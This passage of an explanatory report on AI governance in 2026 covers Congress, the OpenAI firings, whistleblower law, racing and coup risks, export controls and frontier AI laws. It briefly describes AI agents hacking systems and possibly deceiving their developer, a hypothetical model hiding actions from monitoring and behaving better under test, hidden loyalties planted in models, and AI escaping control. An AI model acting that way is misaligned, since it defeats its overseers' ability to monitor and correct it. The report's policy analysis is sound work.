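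The politicians who controlled the legislative timetable did not act. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the November elections. Mike Johnson, its Republican speaker, signalled that it would not act before then and warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. A senior Democrat on one committee was also sceptical, telling Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility.

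None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) had listed only one enacted law among the AI measures it follows, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two more plans from Democrats, a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers and a framework for catastrophic risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. New York City moved faster than Congress to hear from Coxon, though a city can do little about training runs elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the City Council on 5 October, while the council considered its own package of AI bills.

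Coxon's warning reached the public, and dozens of legislators believed it, but Congress has not acted on it. Only three months have passed, which is a short time for Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and when they take control in January 2027, their committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas. Most bills will still need sixty votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

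It is also unclear how much of the reaction Coxon caused. In their letter demanding a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems, which was the kind of evidence Coxon's post lacked. Amodei called for a joint slowdown four days after the post, and Coxon welcomed this as a substantial step, but the companies were already working together by then. The resignation probably sped up and amplified a debate that the summer's incidents had already started.

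### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety there, around the end of September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied the next day.

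OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was not more specific.

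The researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a separate explanation for each of them:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says he followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still working them out. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR.
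- **Balesni** was negotiating commitments between companies to preserve monitorability, meaning that people can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

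They also deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press, and argue that the leak damaged their own efforts. Their main complaint is that if OpenAI can dismiss people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, nobody there knows what is allowed. They asked the company to write down how employees may cooperate with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it.

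These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what their instructions said at the time. OpenAI has records of this but has not published them.

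Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI for such facts on 29 October, in a letter with eleven sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November (Constantin 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, which disappearing messages make harder to prove or disprove.

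OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had answered an earlier letter about the break-in, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called that answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs of what its agents did. Members of the minority party can ask a company for records but cannot compel it to hand them over. The October letter also urged OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused, although OpenAI had already disclosed that it had resumed training.

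The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three say they were doing their jobs and disclosed no secret. They had spoken up through channels they believed their employer approved. If they are right, the dismissals harm safety more than punishing a leaker would, because outside evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them.

### How often employees expose fraud

Corporate fraud offers a base rate. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and traced who had brought each one to light. Employees did so in 17 per cent of the cases in which someone outside top management exposed the fraud, more than most of the bodies with a duty to look for it:

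| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

The rest came from financial analysts, investors and others. Of the employees in the study whose names were known, 82 per cent said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Money made a large difference. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where American law often lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, and 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the industries may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that many more employees know about wrongdoing than report it.

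These figures cover only frauds that came to light, so they do not show how often a warning succeeds. They probably also overstate the chances that a warning about AI would succeed. Fraud is illegal, it leaves accounts that investigators can check, and the SEC can punish it. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe may be warning about a lawful project and a harm that has not yet happened. A study of fraud is a better guide to how employers treat people who speak up, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

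### What the law protects

American law mostly protects private employees who report particular kinds of lawbreaking. A researcher who reports a lawful but dangerous training run may have no protection. New rules in California and Europe go further, as would a federal bill, though to different degrees.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it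 what they are doing about the report.

The protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, would probably not have qualified, and a post on X is not a report to any of the recipients listed in the law. The law would probably not have protected Korbak for what he told METR either, because METR isn't a listed recipient.

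The federal bill would cover more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect reports of security failures and of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in. Under present law it is unclear whether that person could safely have told the government. The bill would probably have protected them, while SB 53 might not have, since the break-in killed nobody. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the whistleblower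 bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers can report to their employer or directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous channel for them. Workers can also go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that then punishes the worker has to prove it had another reason. The directive protects public warnings better than SB 53 does, but it covers only reports about breaches of the law, and a company can comply with the AI Act while building something its staff consider reckless.

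It is difficult everywhere to prove why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, so her colleagues have to guess what would happen to them if they objected.

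All these protections make reporting safer. They could considerably strengthen the early part of the chain, especially if Congress added rewards like those in health care, but they do not oblige any authority to stop a dangerous project.

### Whether worried employees should leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Hubinger, who agrees with Coxon about the danger, has chosen to stay. Korbak and coauthors, writing on the same day as Bengio, called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense" and urged them to keep holding the company to its mission. They did not ask these former colleagues to leave.

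Much of this disagreement is about replaceability, meaning how well the company would do the same work after someone left. Suppose a safety team of twenty lowers its company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 6 to 5 per cent, and four rivals each have an independent 5 per cent chance. On average, each member lowers the total risk by about 0.04 percentage points. If one leaves and the company hires someone who achieves four-fifths as much, the total risk rises by about 0.008 points.

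A public resignation could easily reduce risk by more than the lost work would have. Rules that halved every developer's risk would lower the total risk from 22.6 to 11.9 per cent. If nobody filled the post, the resignation would have to raise the chance of such rules by about 1 in 260 to make up for the lost work. With the replacement, an increase of 1 in 1,300 would be enough. If the whole team left and nobody replaced it, their departure would have to raise the chance by about 8 percentage points.

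Resigning publicly is better than staying if people listen, but few resignations attract even a thousandth of the attention that Coxon's did, and each new one is less of a surprise. Resigning quietly is usually worse than staying, since the employee gives up their safety work and persuades nobody. The exception is someone whose work mainly makes models more capable, as Coxon's did. If that person is hard to replace, leaving slows the company a little even without a public statement. If they are easy to replace, leaving changes little unless they speak out. The Manhattan Project, for example, carried on after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it in 1944.

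Someone who stays must also assume that managers will listen when it matters, or at least that safety staff can do useful work without their full support. Outside evaluators also need people inside the company to explain what is being evaluated. But the company grants employees their influence and can withdraw it, as the three researchers discovered. They could still publish a letter afterward, but they could no longer investigate OpenAI's models.

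Hirschman described a trap for people who stay in an organisation to prevent something worse. The more dangerous the organisation becomes, the more necessary they feel, so their best reason to leave becomes a reason to stay. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as managers overruling a safety team on a serious risk or ending outside audits, and by telling a colleague. This requires no sacrifice while things go well, and it makes the later decision depend less on how indispensable the employee feels.

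## One government or leader in control of the strongest AI

A government can order AI developers to stop, whereas an employee can only warn and a company can only slow itself down. A government has courts, inspectors and an army, and it can take over or close an AI company. Some strategists therefore favour a plan like the US National Project, in which one state gets so far ahead in AI that it can impose safety measures on every other country.

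The plan assumes that the state's lead will be large, that this lead will give it control over rivals, and that those rivals won't attack before the project is finished. It also assumes that the winner will use its power with restraint when nobody is left to oppose it.

### The singleton

Such a plan would create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens disagreed as much as those of any democracy do now.

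A singleton can solve coordination problems that independent states may not be able to. It has no rival to race against, so it can develop AI as slowly as it likes. The drawback is that everything depends on one decision-maker. When a state ruins its economy today, other states overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

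Bostrom thought humanity would probably form a singleton eventually, but warned that creating one by force would be risky while opponents still had significant power. States could also form one gradually by agreement, with no decisive actor. So the advantages of a singleton don't justify letting one state build it alone.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known proposal for a state-led project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the American government to take charge of building AGI by about 2027 or 2028, and thought superintelligence would give its owner "complete dominance" over everyone without it. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, then set up an international safety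 regime from a position of strength. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

This plan relies on the same lead for both safety and dominance. If the United States is twelve months ahead and has to stay nine months ahead to dominate China, it can spend only three months on alignment.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds it unclear how the later stages of Aschenbrenner's plan were supposed to work. He seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent an American superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. It would also have to care about safety after winning the race. The three risks in the title are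 that a rival wins the race, that the race causes a war, and that nobody can control the resulting AI.

### Whether a lead becomes control

A state that leads in AI may still be unable to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15 but achieve little against one at level 29, whereas advocates of racing tend to assume that some level gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and a state with a better model still needs factories to build them.

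Large leads are hard to keep because rivals can steal or imitate a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security was generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that cannot steal a model can train its own on the model's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

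An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might put one state far ahead before its rivals could react. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the racing plan depends on such a jump, because other states could keep up or intervene in time if progress were gradual. But sudden progress also leaves the least time to work out how to control the new systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests also become much less useful, because a project that must keep going to stay ahead can do little with a result showing that it should stop.

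The plan is therefore most dangerous in the circumstances where it could succeed. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so someone who expects alignment to be easy could accept their argument on this point and still want to race.

Controlling a nuclear power would also require some way to neutralise its weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect the weapons even from a superintelligence. They reply that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a reason to be uncertain whether a superintelligence could neutralise the weapons, and a government would be gambling if it staked its security on an ability that nobody can yet describe.

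### Rivals that strike first

Katzke and Futerman think a national project faces a dilemma over spying. If rivals can steal its work, it loses its lead. If they can't, they may see an attack as their only way to avoid permanent defeat. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

They see three ways out, each with a problem. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or rivals might hold back because they expect to win themselves, but they would expect this only if the race were so close that it left no time for safety.

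The dilemma is incomplete because a government can half believe in superintelligence. It might take the idea seriously enough to fund a project but not enough to risk war with a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons for doubting that states would attack. But they think the danger would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A race could therefore seem safe for years and become dangerous near the end, with little time left to negotiate.

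### Deterrence instead of monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to deter states from trying to build a superintelligence alone. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried could expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare the scheme to nuclear deterrence and combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to remain competitive in chips and the economy.

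MAIM has no single winner, so nobody has to trust one state's restraint. But it is not an institutional process like a treaty's, because each government decides alone when a rival has gone too far. If two states each had a 1 per cent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be 18 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the scheme worth studying but probably temporary. Sabotage can delay a large data centre, but algorithms and chips keep improving, and eventually a smaller and better hidden project might be enough. If companies also become good at defending themselves against hackers, missiles will be the only threat left. The scheme also won't deter a government that thinks superintelligence is harmless or that its rivals are bluffing.

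They do not conclude that deterrence is worse than racing, since a race could also lead to nuclear war. MAIM might buy time for alignment research and for an agreement that removes the need for threats. On that view, MAIM is a stopgap rather than a lasting end state like the singleton.

### What a self-interested state should do

Whether a state should race depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. The table gives one state's payoff in each case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the usual argument for racing and then revise it twice.

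| View of the race | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After also doubting that a lead gives control | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the top two rows, racing is always better. In the third, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but by their numbers it still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and slightly better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does.

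They argue that it does, because a state that races frightens others into racing. If the rival is certain to race when this state does, holding back is worthwhile as long as it gives at least a one in three chance that the rival will hold back too. Their case therefore depends mostly on how much one state's choice affects the other's. They think the two countries were not yet racing in 2025, and Rendall and colleagues still found in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If that is right, the United States could push China into a race by starting one.

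As in the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues' model, each state in Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma" will hold back if it expects the other to. Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. With those two payoffs switched back, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. Verification could therefore work even if it were far from perfect. But this threshold depends on mutual restraint being worth 10, and would rise to 50 per cent if it were worth only 3.

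They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States believes its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers defeat as bad as extinction, racing looks like the smaller risk. But if China's superintelligence would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and an American success would prevent China from building it, racing is the worse choice when the United States considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination by China.

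### Who controls the project at home

A project strong enough to defeat every foreign army could also overpower its own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people controlling it would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the public, so a project meant to protect liberal democracy might end it. Racing increases this risk because the project has to work fast and in secret.

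Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Throughout history, people who wanted to seize power have needed help from many others. A coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, so they can stop it by refusing. AI that can fight, plan and administer would remove much of this protection.

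Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 people, each of whom has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 100 help is 0.6 per cent. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all help is 60 per cent. Real soldiers do not decide independently, since many will join whichever side they expect to win, but a leader who needs fewer people still has fewer who could refuse.

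Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then spread into the army and civil service before anyone noticed. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons, hack its opponents and plan its takeover.

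Their safeguards are meant to restore the possibility of refusal:

- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup and let independent teams test whether they do.
- Auditors should check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties.
- Companies should share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone.
- Armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.
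- Governments should avoid putting all frontier development into one project unless other risks make it necessary.

Sharing powerful models, the last of these safeguards, conflicts directly with Aschenbrenner's plan. It also gives thieves and terrorists more places to find the models. Someone also has to enforce the safeguards against the leader they are supposed to restrain. In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. A government that can punish a supplier for such limits can probably also obtain models without them.

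### How much individual leaders matter

If one person ends up in control, the outcome may depend a great deal on who it is. It is hard to measure how much leaders matter, because countries often change leaders when things are already going badly. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death, and tested whether it changed more than it ordinarily would.

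Jones and Olken found that leaders affected growth in autocracies, most clearly where the leader had faced few constraints, but they detected no effect in democracies. Overall, they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which makes an economy 16 per cent larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

A leader's effect on economic growth is only a rough guide to their effect on decisions about AI, because a democratic leader with little influence over the economy may still have great freedom on war or national security. But the contrast between democracies and autocracies suggests that constraints on leaders make a country less dependent on one person's qualities, and a secret national AI project would have few such constraints.

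Gautam Mukunda argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that political parties and long careers in office usually filter out unusual candidates, so the ones who remain tend to make similar decisions. Leaders who bypass this process vary much more. Mukunda compared American presidents' earlier political experience with historians' rankings and found that the less experienced ones were more often near the top or the bottom. Abraham Lincoln had served only one term in Congress. Winston Churchill had far more experience, but his party had kept him out of government for a decade, and he came to power only because of war.

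The rankings are subjective, and a crisis can both bring an outsider to power and give that person a chance to be great. If Mukunda is right, though, greater variety among leaders is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Suppose leaders' judgement is normally distributed, and any leader whose judgement is more than three units below average causes a catastrophe. About 1 in 740 leaders would cause one if the standard deviation were one unit, and about 1 in 15 if it were two. Exceptionally good leaders would become more common by the same amount, but they could not make up for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

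### The order of 12 June 2026

An executive can act quickly, as President Trump did on 2 June 2026 when he signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the order ruled out mandatory licensing but laid some of the groundwork for it, including a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

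Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, which it had released that week, or to the more capable Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

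The department gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders could not judge between the two accounts without seeing the government's evidence.

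The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department had sent one company a confidential notice that it needed an export licence. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. It also had to treat answering a user's question as exporting the model, although the user never receives the model. The department could argue that distillation lets foreign companies copy a model through its answers, but the export rules do not treat merely potential access as a release of technology. One firm sued on 23 June.

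The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, even though the president's order had disclaimed any power of approval.

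Some critics suspected that a grudge was behind the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials, and saw the order as part of the administration's feud with Anthropic. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because later that month the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and the government cleared a wider release in July. But this was a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

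Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls it an involuntary system of approval in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

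The Commerce Department had withdrawn two models worldwide within hours, whereas Congress passed no law in the three months after Coxon's warning. That speed would be valuable if a model were about to cause a disaster. But the order restricted access and did not stop Anthropic from training new models. No public evidence shows whether it prevented any harm, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials should do the same again.

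Acting quickly does not require this much secrecy. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Federal judges already work under a similar rule. They can issue an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it or the other side consents. Under that rule, the order of 12 June would have lapsed by 26 June unless the government had given a judge a reason to keep it in force.

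## Laws, inspections and treaties as the means of safety

The 14-day limit on an emergency restraining order lets a judge act at once but soon forces a second look at the decision. Laws and treaties on AI apply the same idea more widely, by dividing the work of preventing a disaster among legislators, companies, inspectors and courts. An institutional process of this kind has five steps:

1. Legislators or treaty members set a rule.
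2. Regulators obtain information about what developers are doing.
3. Somebody independent of the developers checks that information.
4. A court or regulator stops a breach or makes it costly.
5. Legislators or regulators revise the rule after failures.

### One training run

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in yearly revenue starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. (Operations are single calculations, such as additions, and their total is the usual measure of a run's size.) The company plans to use the model for its own AI research before selling it. Partway through, the model learns to hide some of its actions from the company's monitoring.

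Lawmakers usually regulate only training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, a company could train an equally capable one in two years with 3.3 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold of 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

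The regulator then needs accurate information. In this case the company knows about the run but not about the concealment, so even an honest report would be wrong. An independent tester might find what the company missed if the tester sees the model before the company relies on it and the model doesn't behave better when tested.

A penalty has to be large enough to make the company wait for the test. If waiting costs $100 million and regulators catch half of all breaches, a company that cares only about money will wait only if the penalty exceeds $200 million.

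If the model then causes limited damage, legislators can close the gap that let it through. This ability to learn is the main advantage of a process over a single decision, but it does not help if people permanently lose control of the model.

A dangerous run gets through if any of the first four steps fails. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, the process stops 41 per cent of dangerous runs. Three independent processes with the same odds would together stop 79 per cent, but only 61 per cent if all three use the same threshold and rely on the same company report.

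### California and New York

California's SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to disclose information. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about the model's catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

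The imagined company could comply with all this and still continue. SB 53 does not require notice of a training run, and the report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access to the model. The company also sends the state a summary of its own assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If it breaks the law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of the company's revenue.

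SB 53 also sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because the law makes it possible to punish a company for ignoring its own framework, an ambitious promise is riskier for a company than a modest one. But a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's, which dropped a general promise to pause, would be lawful if the company explained it.

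Industry pressure helps to explain why the law is so mild. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators answered opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody, might have to be reported only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. However, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so legislators may have had to choose between a mild law and none.

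New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act also creates an oversight office that can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* shows that New York, like California, will normally receive summaries of internal risks every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

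Like a licensing rule, the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the required contents that Pozza and colleagues list are names, addresses and major owners, and none of them concern the model's safety. The oversight office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, which adds up to $365,000 over a year.

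New York also shows how slow this route can be. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the law will take effect a year and a half after that vote. The oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration had opened. The office's power to write rules should shorten later delays, if it has enough staff to use it.

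### Audits, tests and lawsuits

Illinois is adding the independent check that California dropped. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028. A company could also start and finish a training run between two audits. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, auditors exposed only 10 per cent of the cases.

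The European Union's AI Act comes closest to supplying all five steps. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, order a developer to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imagined company, 3 per cent is $600 million, enough to make waiting worthwhile. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover one that an American company used only for its own research.

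In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay matters little for a dangerous training run, which falls under the rules for general-purpose models, but it shows that lawmakers can still postpone a duty already written into law.

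The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models directly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access, but the institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. Testers can evidently keep up with AI much better than legislators can, but the institute depends on companies for access, and its findings do not oblige companies to stop anything.

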